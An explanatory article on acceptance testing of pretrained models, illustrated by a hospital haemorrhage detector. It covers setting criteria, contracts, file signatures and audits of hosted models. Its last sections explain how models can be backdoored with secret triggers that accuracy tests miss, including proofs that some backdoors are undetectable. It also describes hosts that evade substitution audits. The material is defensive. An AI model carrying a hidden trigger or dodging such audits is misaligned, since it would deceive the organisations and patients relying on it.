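# Acceptance testing of pretrained models before they are built into larger systems

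## What acceptance testing is, and how a model differs from a manufactured part

Acceptance testing is how a buyer decides whether to take a delivered item. The buyer sets criteria in advance, tests the item against them, and then accepts it, rejects it, or accepts it on conditions both sides agreed earlier. Engineers have long tested pumps, resistors and payroll software this way. Organisations that buy or download machine-learning models trained by others now have to make the same decision.

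A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the program's outputs fitted a set of example data. A component is a trained model that comes from outside and will be one part of a larger system. The supplier is whoever trained, publishes, hosts or sells it, and the integrator is the organisation that accepts it and builds it into a system. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that flags brain haemorrhage on CT scans, so that radiologists read the flagged scans first. The model is the component, the company selling it is the supplier, and the hospital is the integrator. The larger system includes the scanner, the software that moves the images, the worklist and the radiologists.

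The main reason to test a component before building it into a larger system is to reduce cost. NASA advises its engineers to find as many errors as they can at the lowest level of integration, where corrections disrupt the project least. The European space standards body ECSS (2012) reports from experience that incomplete ground testing leads to late discovery of design and workmanship problems, or to failures in orbit.

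### Acceptance, qualification, verification and validation

These four words overlap in ordinary use, but NASA distinguishes them more strictly than most. For example, suppose a company designs a new radio receiver and builds ten of them for ten satellites.

Verification is the process of confirming that the receiver meets its specified requirements. NASA recognises four methods. Engineers can test the receiver (measure its sensitivity on a bench), analyse it (calculate how hot the circuit will run), inspect it (check that the label has the right serial number) or demonstrate it (have a technician connect the plug while wearing gloves).

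Validation tests whether the receiver does what the customer wanted when typical users operate it under realistic conditions. In NASA's wording, the question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?" and the question for validation is "Was the right end product realized?" A receiver can meet its entire specification and still fail validation, for instance if the specification named a frequency that the ground station no longer uses.

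Qualification is the part of verification in which engineers test a design at the extremes of the expected environment to show that it works with margin. For hardware, the margin is typically 10 °C beyond the predicted temperatures and 6 decibels beyond the predicted vibration. The company qualifies the design once, however many receivers it builds, and repeats the tests only if the design changes. The tests stress the unit so much that nobody should fly it afterwards.

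Acceptance testing, in NASA's sense, is a smaller set of checks on each of the ten receivers, at levels no harsher than real service. The checks are meant to show that each unit conforms to the design that already passed qualification. A short vibration test of receiver number seven is informative only because another unit of the same design survived a much longer and harsher one.

Items that exist only once can be tested more cheaply. NASA calls them protoflight hardware. Engineers test the unit at the severe levels of a qualification test, but for the short duration of an acceptance test, and then fly the same unit. The Goddard Space Flight Center usually works this way, and wrote NASA's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* around the practice.

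Software buyers use "acceptance" more broadly than NASA does. For them, an acceptance test is any test the customer uses to decide, against criteria set beforehand, whether to take the system. It usually includes a good deal of validation. This broader meaning is the one that fits models, as the hardware checks described below will show.

### Four hardware checks and the defects they catch

The simplest check is the functional test. A technician feeds the receiver a known signal, measures the output and compares it with the tolerance in the technical data. This catches assembly errors, dead parts and units that work but not well enough. Technicians usually repeat the test before, during and after the other tests, since a unit that passes when cold may fail when hot.

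An environmental test exposes the unit to heat, cold, vibration, shock, humidity or pressure changes. What the test reveals depends on its severity. NASA runs its qualification tests above normal levels to learn how much margin a design has in the worst case. At the milder acceptance level, the same equipment reveals bad workmanship, such as a loose connector.

Some tests destroy the item, such as firing an explosive bolt, so the buyer tests a sample and judges the lot by it. For explosives and batteries, a typical rule is to test a tenth of the production lot, and at least ten units, and to reject the whole lot if any unit fails. Sampling catches faults that many units share, such as those caused by a contaminated batch of material, but will probably miss a fault in a single unit.

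Run-in, also called burn-in or stress screening, targets latent defects. A weak solder joint may pass every functional test on the day of manufacture and break in its first week of use. Reliability engineers call such early failures infant mortality. Manufacturers therefore run new units for a while, often through repeated temperature cycles and vibration, to make the weak ones fail in the factory. The units that survive are, as a group, more reliable than unscreened units.

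### What changes when the part is a model

Receivers built to the same design differ slightly from each other, and most hardware acceptance testing exists to catch such variation. Copies of a weights file are identical unless one has been corrupted or altered, which comparing the files will reveal, so testing one copy tests the design. Testing also does the copy no harm, so the integrator can run trials as severe as it likes on the file it will use. The protoflight unit comes close to this, but it ages a little with every test.

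A model's inputs do vary. The hospital's model will process scans of thousands of different heads, and it will be right about some and wrong about others. The test therefore needs a sample of scans, which ought to resemble those the hospital actually sees. The size of that sample requires a separate calculation. Engineers call the frequencies of the various kinds of input in real use the operational profile. The same model file can also give slightly different outputs on a different processor, at a different numerical precision or after different preprocessing. Many text-generating models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can yield different answers.

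A model's weights do not wear out, and it has no solder joints that might fail early, so its own condition makes it no more likely to fail in its first week than in its fiftieth. Software in general tends to fail because people change it. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), from the US Food and Drug Administration, reports an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures accounted for 242 of them, and 192 of those (79%) came from defects introduced by changes to the software after its initial production and distribution. The recalled software was presumably mostly hand-written code, so the percentage is weak evidence about models. But changes can cause problems in models too, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour in places where nobody intended a change.

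The most fundamental difference is probably that the model lacks a specification. The FDA uses the regulatory definition of a specification, "a document that states requirements", and adds that it usually indicates how to check conformity with them. Such a document can give the receiver's correct output for every permitted input, but nobody can write one that does this for the haemorrhage model. If radiologists could state which patterns of pixels are a bleed, the supplier could have programmed that rule instead of training a model. A requirement can instead cover a population of scans, for example that the model must flag at least a certain share of the bleeds that a panel of radiologists finds. The supplier's documentation may report such a share, but only for the supplier's data and the use the supplier had in mind.

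This changes how work is divided between qualification and acceptance. The receiver's buyer can rely on a few quick checks because somebody has already proved the design for the conditions of use. The hospital often has no such proof for its own scanners and patients, so its acceptance test has to supply part of it. FDA gives a similar responsibility to manufacturers who put off-the-shelf software into medical devices. They must ensure that the software performs as intended in their application, and if its developer has done too little, they must work out what more is necessary.

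| Hardware check | Defect it catches | Counterpart for a model | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Wrong assembly, dead parts, output outside tolerance | Running the model on inputs whose right answers the integrator knows | Hardware mostly behaves smoothly between two tested points; a model can be right on one scan and wrong on a near-identical one |
| Environmental test | Thin design margins; at milder levels, bad workmanship | Degraded or unfamiliar inputs, different computing hardware, heavy load | Temperature has a scale with two ends; no single scale orders all the ways in which scans can differ |
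| Sampling from a lot | Faults that many units in a batch share | A sample of inputs that follows the operational profile | The lot is complete when the buyer samples it; the model's future inputs do not exist yet, and their mix can shift |
| Run-in | Latent defects that cause early failures | A silent run, in which the model processes live inputs and nobody acts on its outputs | Screening removes weak units, so the survivors are better; after a silent run the model is the same and only the integrator knows more |

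Hardware buyers can also compare units of the same design with each other. They may reject one of ten receivers because it behaves unlike the other nine, even if it passes every criterion. A model's buyer mostly can't do this, because a model with one set of weights has no other units to compare it with.

### Three forms of delivery

How much of this an integrator can do depends on what the supplier hands over.

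A weights file gives the integrator the most access. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual package from a public model hub as the model's architecture, its weights, and metadata such as training datasets, preprocessing steps and evaluation metrics. The integrator can confirm that the file is the one it asked for, keep it unchanged for years, run any number of tests without the supplier watching, and examine the model's internal values as it runs. It can seldom inspect the training data. It must also assemble everything around the weights, and a mistake there, such as scaling images to the wrong range, can look just like a bad model.

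With a hosted service, the supplier keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers. The integrator sends an input and gets an output, sometimes with a score. It can test the model's behaviour as thoroughly as its budget and the supplier's usage limits permit, but it cannot examine the weights, and it has only the supplier's word that the model has not changed since it was tested. The integrator must also send its test inputs to the supplier, which may be enough for a hospital to reject the service regardless of the model's accuracy.

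A finished product has the model sealed inside software or a device, together with the preprocessing, the alarm threshold and the screen that the user sees. The invented hospital would most likely receive a model in this form. It could run its own scans through the product and count the flags, but it might never see the underlying scores, so it could not tell how close a missed case came to the alarm threshold. It might not know how many models the product contains. The advantage is that the supplier has already assembled the parts and, ideally, tested them together. A regulator may also have examined the product for a stated use, which the hospital should compare with its own.

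### How projects actually combine pretrained models

Yasmin and colleagues studied how open-source developers use pretrained models, including whether they use a single model unchanged. They started with 28,575 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that load models from two public hubs, Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. From those with at least 100 stars (the site's measure of popularity), they drew a random sample of 650. Excluding tutorials, toolkits and similar projects left 401 that rely on a pretrained model for a core function. The researchers read the code of these projects as it stood in February 2024.

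Of the 401 projects, 208 used more than one pretrained model. In 149 of these, changing a setting swapped one model for another in the same role. In 92, the models did different jobs, such as one for speech and one for text. Some projects fell into both groups. Developers adapted models far more often than they used them as delivered. They removed a model's last layers, added new ones, changed settings or trained the model further.

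In 59% of the cases, the model served as a feature extractor, turning an image or a text into a list of numbers for a later step to use. This makes acceptance testing awkward, because there is no correct list to compare the output with. An integrator can check the list's length and format, but can only learn whether it is any good by attaching the later step and measuring the result there. Functional tests of the model alone, like those an integrator would run on a receiver, hardly exist. The haemorrhage detector is easier to test because its output is a claim about a patient that a radiologist can check.

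Yasmin and colleagues also found interactions between models in 200 projects and sorted these interactions into four types. In 42%, one model passed its output to another as input, and in 45%, a pretrained model scored another model's outputs during training. In 9%, a pretrained model evaluated another's results, and in 4%, it filtered or refined them, as when a safety checker screens generated images. When one model's output is another's input, a small change in the first model can break the second without any error message.

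The projects kept poor records of the models they used. In 236 of them, the models' names appeared only in the source code, and only 47 specified which version of a model to load. Without a specified version, a program may fetch whatever the hub currently offers under that name, so the system may no longer run the file that underwent acceptance testing.

These are popular open-source projects, many built on models from 2019 to 2022, and the sample excludes commercial hosted services. Yasmin and colleagues also did not systematically study how the developers tested. A hospital supplier under regulation presumably keeps better records, so the percentages should not be applied to medicine. But in any field, an integrator that adapts an accepted model by replacing its last layer and retraining it is running a model that nobody has accepted. Similarly, testing one of several interchangeable models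 leaves the others untested.

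## Setting the acceptance criteria before testing

Nobody can write a complete specification for a model like the haemorrhage detector, so the integrator has to work out for itself what the model must achieve. The integrator can do this before seeing the model, because those requirements depend on the larger system and what could go wrong in it.

### From the system's hazards to a measurable requirement

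*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for deriving such requirements. The method is carried out while a model is being developed, and most of its six stages concern the training data, the training and the checks that follow. An integrator buying a finished model can't complete all six stages, but it can complete the first two, which produce a list of requirements.

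The engineers start by listing the hazards of the whole system and identifying which wrong outputs of the component could contribute to each. They also need a description of the system's surroundings and its other parts, because another part may catch the component's errors. For example, if a conventional sensor also detects obstacles, the requirements for the model can be looser. A person who checks the output can have the same effect, though people tend to trust a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

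This produces a requirement in plain language that does not mention machine learning. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and its object detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. The engineers then translate that requirement into measurable quantities. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person, and the model must detect people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Besides these performance requirements, the method calls for robustness requirements, for instance that the model works in all the lighting conditions the car will encounter and whatever the pedestrian's pose.

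Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from the component and what they manage to write down, and they doubt that anyone can write a complete set of requirements for a setting as open as a street. They suggest that domain experts review the requirements, or that engineers simulate a system whose component meets them and watch what happens. The simulation is probably less likely to miss a gap, since a reviewer can easily imagine a better component than the one the requirements describe.

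### The hospital's requirement

The invented hospital reads 20,000 head CT scans a year, and 5% of them (1,000) show a haemorrhage. The supplier claims that its model flags 95% of scans with a haemorrhage (its sensitivity) and leaves 94% of scans without one unflagged (its specificity). If both claims hold at this hospital, the model will flag 950 of the 1,000 haemorrhages each year and miss 50. It will also wrongly flag 6% of the other 19,000 scans, or 1,140 false alarms.

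Accuracy, the share of all scans that the model gets right, would be a bad criterion here because a model that never flagged anything would score 95%, while the supplier's model would score about 94%.

The hospital's list of hazards might begin like this:

| Hazard | How the model contributes | What else could prevent harm | Requirement on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with a haemorrhage waits too long | It leaves the scan unflagged | A radiologist still reads the scan in its normal turn | Minimum sensitivity |
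| An urgent scan waits behind false alarms | It flags scans that show no haemorrhage | Radiologists can dismiss a false alarm quickly | Minimum specificity |
| The flag comes too late to change the reading order | It takes too long to process the scan | Very little when the department is busy | Maximum time from scan to flag |
| Staff assume the model checked a scan that it could not process | It gives no output and no warning | The worklist shows which scans have no result | A visible message for every scan it cannot process |

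To turn the first row into a number, the hospital must decide how many missed haemorrhages it can tolerate. Hawkins and colleagues name three sources for such a limit: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of people who know the setting. Suppose that the hospital asks its radiologists, and they compare the model with current practice. At present nothing flags scans for them. When the model misses a haemorrhage, a radiologist still reads the scan in its normal turn, so the patient loses a head start but not the diagnosis. On that basis the radiologists decide that they can tolerate 100 missed cases a year among the 1,000:

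required sensitivity = 1 − (tolerable misses ÷ expected cases) = 1 − (100 ÷ 1,000) = 90%

The hospital can check this figure with a simple version of the simulation described above. The hospital takes last year's 1,000 haemorrhages, leaves a random 100 unflagged, and calculates how long those patients would have waited with the flagged scans read first.

The limit of 100 misses depends on how the hospital uses the flags. If radiologists left unflagged scans until the next morning, 100 misses would be far too many, and the 50 implied by the supplier's claim might be too many as well. The required sensitivity also depends on the number of cases. If the hospital took over a neighbouring emergency department and began to see 1,500 haemorrhages a year, 90% sensitivity would mean 150 misses, and the hospital would need about 93.3% to stay at 100.

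An overall figure can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 haemorrhages are of one hard-to-see type, and the model misses half of those and none of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, although its sensitivity for that type is only 50%. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30. The hospital may therefore want a separate minimum sensitivity for the types of haemorrhage that most need fast treatment.

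The acceptance criteria also need a limit on false alarms, because a model that flags every scan has 100% sensitivity. At the specificity the supplier claims, the model would raise about three false alarms a day, and slightly more than half of all its flags would be false. The radiologists should say before the test whether they would still open flagged scans promptly at that rate.

### Stating the operating domain

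The hospital has to describe the set of scans to which the 90% requirement applies. For the haemorrhage model, this operating domain might be scans of adult emergency and ward patients, taken without contrast dye on the hospital's own three scanners. The hospital might exclude anyone who has recently had brain surgery.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest working out what belongs in such a description by listing the ways inputs can vary: differences between patients, outside influences such as the limits of the sensor, and the known failure modes of the technology. In their example of a cancer-screening model, images come from different X-ray devices, or from the same device with different settings, so the engineers must define which devices and settings they allow.

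Local practice can matter as much as equipment. For example, models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care units are highly sensitive to the units' admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity. The haemorrhage model could have a similar problem if doctors began ordering head scans for milder injuries. The description of the domain should therefore record who orders the scans and why.

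### Fixing the pass mark

The hospital should write down its pass mark and the rules for counting before anyone runs the model on the test scans. If the model scores 88% and the rules aren't settled, somebody will argue that 88% is close enough, or that a few of the missed scans were too blurred to count. Both arguments may be honest, but a model can hardly fail a test that allows them after the result is known.

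A human radiologist works without such a number. Hawkins and colleagues observe that society may let an accountable professional interpret a vague standard of acceptable risk. When a model takes over part of the judgement, somebody has to define the standard in advance.

The rules for counting can change the result as much as the pass mark does. The hospital should settle which scans go into the test, which alarm threshold the model uses, and what happens when the model fails to process a scan. The cautious choice is to count a haemorrhage on such a scan as a miss. The hospital must also settle who decides the right answers and how. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled the test cases. When the researchers replaced the majority vote with a verdict that the same specialists reached by adjudication, the same model's measured errors fell by 30% in relative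 terms.

### Recording requirements and evidence

In a large project, several people will share this work, including some employed by the supplier. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes how requirements get lost between such groups. Data scientists may deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the product, because nobody told them about the time limit. The problem gets worse when an organisation outsources the model's development.

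Their remedy is MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt"), a procedure with a supporting software library. The developers and the system's owners first agree on an accuracy goal, and the developers work on the model until it exceeds an agreed baseline. The two sides then negotiate the system's other requirements, such as robustness, fairness and running costs. They write the result as a specification, a list of properties that the model must have. For each property, someone defines a measurement and a validator, a small function that compares the measured value with the acceptable range. The software then combines the specification and the results into a report.

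For the hospital, the property would be that the model finds haemorrhages, the measurement would be its sensitivity on the hospital's labelled scans, and the validator would check that the sensitivity is at least 0.90. Anyone who reads the report later can trace the pass back to the requirement and the evidence.

Later work has made the negotiation more structured. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) describes MLTE's Negotiation Card, a form that covers the deployment environment, the available data and the model's requirements. The two sides then turn broad goals into scenarios with six elements. In software architecture, these are conventionally an event, its source, the part of the system it reaches, the conditions at the time, the desired response and a measure of that response. For the hospital, the event might be a scan arriving from the emergency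 department on a busy night, and the measure would be the minutes until the flag appears. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) adds a set of qualities to consider, meant partly for cases where one organisation develops the model and another builds the system.

There is little evidence so far that MLTE leads to better decisions. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated it empirically, and the 2026 work still lists a user study and a larger evaluation as next steps. MLTE's design also suits developers better than buyers, since developers may revise their goals as they learn what the model can do, while an integrator should stop revising once its acceptance test begins. For a single purchase, a spreadsheet that lists each requirement with its measurement, pass mark and result would probably do the same job.

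### What to obtain from the supplier

The integrator needs five things from the supplier before it can plan a useful test.

- An exact version identifier, which should cover the preprocessing and the alarm threshold as well as the weights.
- A summary of the training data, so that the hospital can compare the supplier's patients and scanners with its own. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients. The hospital should also ask whether any of its own scans went into the training, because a test on those scans would flatter the model.
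- Test results by subgroup, with the number of cases in each. A sensitivity of 95% among elderly patients means little if it comes from 20 scans.
- Known limits, including the kinds of input that the supplier has never tested. These may rule out part of the operating domain before the hospital spends anything on testing.
- A reference data set with expected outputs. The hospital runs these scans through its own installation and compares the results with the supplier's. A mismatch suggests an installation mistake. A match is no evidence that the model works on the hospital's patients.

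### Contract terms that make testing possible

US federal agencies have rules on contract terms that other buyers can borrow. The main source is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, usually cited as M-25-22. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, but not national security systems or common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

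Agencies must test the systems offered before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", which leaves them some room to skip testing. Their contracts must let them keep monitoring and evaluating the system afterwards, and vendors must provide the access and time for independent evaluation. Agencies must run these evaluations on data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. It is hard to keep the data from the vendor of a hosted service, because the service receives every test input. OMB suggests that agencies consider a testing environment on their own networks. If an agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must monitor them closely and, where practicable, demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

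OMB has since added to these rules for large language models. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, is mainly about political neutrality, but it also affects what vendors must disclose. According to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy and for documents that summarise the model's training, risks and benchmark scores. M-26-04 did not replace the earlier memorandum, M-25-22, which Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) still cited as federal policy in late October 2026.

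That article describes a clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, issued in September 2026 for its own purchases of language models. The clause took effect on 19 October without a formal rulemaking, which GSA plans to hold later. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. When a model's provider announces that it will withdraw the model, the contractor must relay the news within five business days. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor must disclose within seven calendar days any change that makes the system materially worse.

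GSA's clause would not cover the haemorrhage model, which is not a language model, but the hospital could write similar notice periods into its own contract. Thirty days may be too short, because the hospital sees only about 82 new haemorrhages in that time. To test the new version properly, it would need a stored set of test scans or a longer notice period.

Testing a model does little good unless the buyer can reject it. OMB encourages agencies to require either that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. GSA's clause is stronger because it lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. Will notes that the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problems.

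The hospital's contract should include the acceptance criteria, make payment depend on the model passing, and state what happens if it fails. Most suppliers will want a second attempt, which the hospital can allow. If the hospital has shown the supplier which scans the model missed, the second test will need different scans, because the supplier may have tuned the new version on the missed ones.

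## Checking that the delivered model is the promised one and has not been tampered with

Before the hospital tests the haemorrhage model, it should check that it has received the version named in the contract. Otherwise it may test one model and use another. The available checks depend on whether the integrator holds the model's files.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The supplier publishes the hash, and the integrator computes it from the file it received. If the two match, the files are identical.

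The integrator should store the hash with its test results and set up its system to reject any file whose hash differs. This would fix the problem of unspecified versions that Yasmin and colleagues found in open-source projects.

A matching hash is only useful if the published hash is genuine, and someone who breaks into a download page can replace both the model and its hash. Digital signatures solve this problem. The supplier uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can use the supplier's public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a replacement file.

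*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, that signs models of any format and size. Signers can use their own pair of keys, a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. The example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the person checking a model to state whose signature they expect. Otherwise, the check would accept any valid signature, including an attacker's.

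A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the supplier signed it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose as confirming that the model in use is the one its creators intended. A signature is not evidence that the model is accurate or that its creators had good intentions. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not the origin of the training data or the model's later outputs. A supplier that unknowingly trained on corrupted data can still sign the resulting model. The signature also covers only the files the supplier included, so the hospital should ask for one that covers everything the version identifier covers.

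### Files that run code, and bills of materials

A weights file only needs to hold numbers, but some formats can also hold instructions. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saves models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and those steps can call almost any function on the computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that just loading a tampered model can run an attacker's code, and recommends malware scanners as part of the first line of defence.

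The safetensors format avoids this problem because its files contain a description of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions to execute. Recent versions of PyTorch also block most function calls in pickle files by default. Neither measure helps if the model comes with its own Python scripts, as some models on public hubs do. An integrator that has to accept a pickle file can open it on an isolated computer, convert it to safetensors, and then test and hash the converted file.

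A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. For a model, it can record the version and hash, the licence, the older model the supplier started from, the training data sets and the software libraries. It is most useful after delivery. If researchers discover that someone planted harmful examples in a public data set, the hospital can look up whether its model was trained on that data.

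CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main standard formats for recording a model's history, but according to Sharif neither proves cryptographically that the recorded history is true. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims to make such records tamper-proof. A signature would reveal later edits to a record and identify who made it, but the supplier could still have left something out.

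### Comparing a hosted model with a reference

An integrator that uses a hosted service has no file to hash. The host might save money by running a smaller model than it advertises, or a quantised one, meaning a copy that stores its weights at lower precision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this suspicion into a statistical test for language models. The tester needs a trustworthy reference, usually the published weights running on its own computers, and proceeds as follows:

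1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect an average of ten continuations per prompt from the reference and ten from the service, using the same settings. This gives 250 from each. In the main experiments, a continuation had at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Take two continuations of the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Average this count over pairs from the reference, over pairs from the service, and over mixed pairs with one from each.
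4. Add the averages for the reference and the service, then subtract twice the average for the mixed pairs. This is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions.
5. Find out how large the result can get by chance, by drawing both samples from the reference many times. If the service's result is larger than 95% of these, conclude that its outputs differ from the reference.

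For example, suppose that pairs from the reference agree at 12 positions on average, pairs from the service at 14, and mixed pairs at 11:

12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4

If the same model had produced both samples, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to 0. The last step is to determine whether a result of 4 is too large to be due to chance.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 250 continuations from each side, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals, though that change probably matters least to users. When the host replaced the model entirely, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%. The test also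 detected further training more than half the time, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested on Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 met that criterion. The outputs of one company's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

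Those services may have changed since the study. Its coding and chat prompts exposed more differences than its Wikipedia fragments, so integrators should include some prompts from their own use when they test. A different output isn't always worse, since larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in coding accuracy.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, considered hosts that try to avoid detection. When a host sent only 20% of requests to a quantised model, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the quantised version answered every request, far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported. Before relying on a pass, integrators should therefore run a quantised copy themselves and check whether the test detects it. A host could also recognise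 well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues also examined several other checks:

| Check | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | Text outputs | Answers gave only the model family and developer, and a hidden instruction from the host could usually change them |
| Comparing benchmark scores | Published scores | Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8% |
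| Turning off randomness and comparing outputs word for word | Reference weights | Outputs from hosts never exactly matched those from a local copy, across 100 prompts |
| Comparing the probabilities that the model gave each token | Reference weights, and a host that reveals the probabilities | The strongest software check, despite small differences between computers; 4 of 11 providers revealed no probabilities in March 2025 |
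| Trusted hardware that certifies which software and weights it runs | The host's cooperation | Cut total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15% with one |

Trusted hardware gives the best assurance, but the integrator must trust the chip manufacturer and the host must agree to use the hardware. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined host.

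Honest hosts can fail these tests too. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that hosts choose how randomly the model picks its words, which default instructions it receives and which serving software it runs on, usually without documenting these choices. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often an audit mistakes such changes for a different model. The audit flagged 78% of complete replacements and only 8% of small changes in randomness, but it also flagged 61% of changes to reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A buyer would probably want to know about changes in reasoning effort too, since the same weights may give worse answers with less effort. A flag is therefore a good reason to question the host, but it is weak evidence of fraud.

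A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's GPT-5 differed from the official version on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing does not certify an honest service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

Some suppliers of open-weight models check hosts themselves. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published the K2 Vendor Verifier, which compares hosts' tool calls (the model's requests to run other software) with those of Moonshot's own service. The test measures behavior that users care about directly, but because it is public, a host could tune its service to pass it.

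For a closed commercial model, the integrator has no reference weights and may not control the settings. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses the case where users see only a fixed interface by examining the reasoning summaries that the service displays. A simpler option is to save outputs on the day of the acceptance test and later use the two-sample test to compare new outputs with them. This can reveal that the model has changed since acceptance, but it can't show that the accepted model was the promised one.

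The haemorrhage model is easier to check because it should give nearly the same score whenever it processes the same scan. The hospital can store a few hundred scans with their scores and rerun them whenever it has doubts. If the product shows only flags, the hospital will need more scans, since a change in the model might alter many scores without moving any across the threshold for a flag.

### Backdoors and accuracy tests

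All of these checks compare a model with what its supplier intended to deliver. They don't help if the supplier's own version contains a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The supplier may not know about the backdoor, which could have come from a public data set or from an older model that the supplier adapted.

Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from malware in model files. A backdoored model has learned to respond to a trigger, and that behaviour is part of its weights. A malware scanner can miss a backdoor because it looks for malicious code, which the file need not contain.

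Accuracy tests are likely to miss tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company could have made the model approve any application that contains a slight alteration known only to the company. The bank's test applications would not contain the alteration, so the model would do as well on them as one that had not been tampered with.

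Likewise, if none of the hospital's test scans contains the trigger, a backdoored model can have exactly the same sensitivity and specificity as a clean one. A larger test set would help find ordinary rare errors because it would include more difficult cases, but it would hardly help find a trigger that never occurs by chance.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical method. Their result depends on what the buyer can inspect.

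Anyone who controls the training can put a backdoor into any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that a buyer who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption, so few people would reject it to avoid this result.

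Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even with the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, but their proofs cover only two simple training methods. One is called Random Fourier Features, and the other trains a network with a single hidden layer. Both build the model from features chosen at random. The proof for Random Fourier Features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and some modern encryption relies on problems of this kind. The proof for the single-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a small group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

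The results for buyers who have the weights do not cover the deep networks that integrators usually buy, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether those results extend to other popular training methods. Inspecting weights may therefore still reveal most backdoors in practice. Buyers of a hosted service or a sealed product are in a worse position, because no feasible amount of querying can rule out every backdoor in a classifier. If they don't trust whoever trained it, they have to accept some risk.

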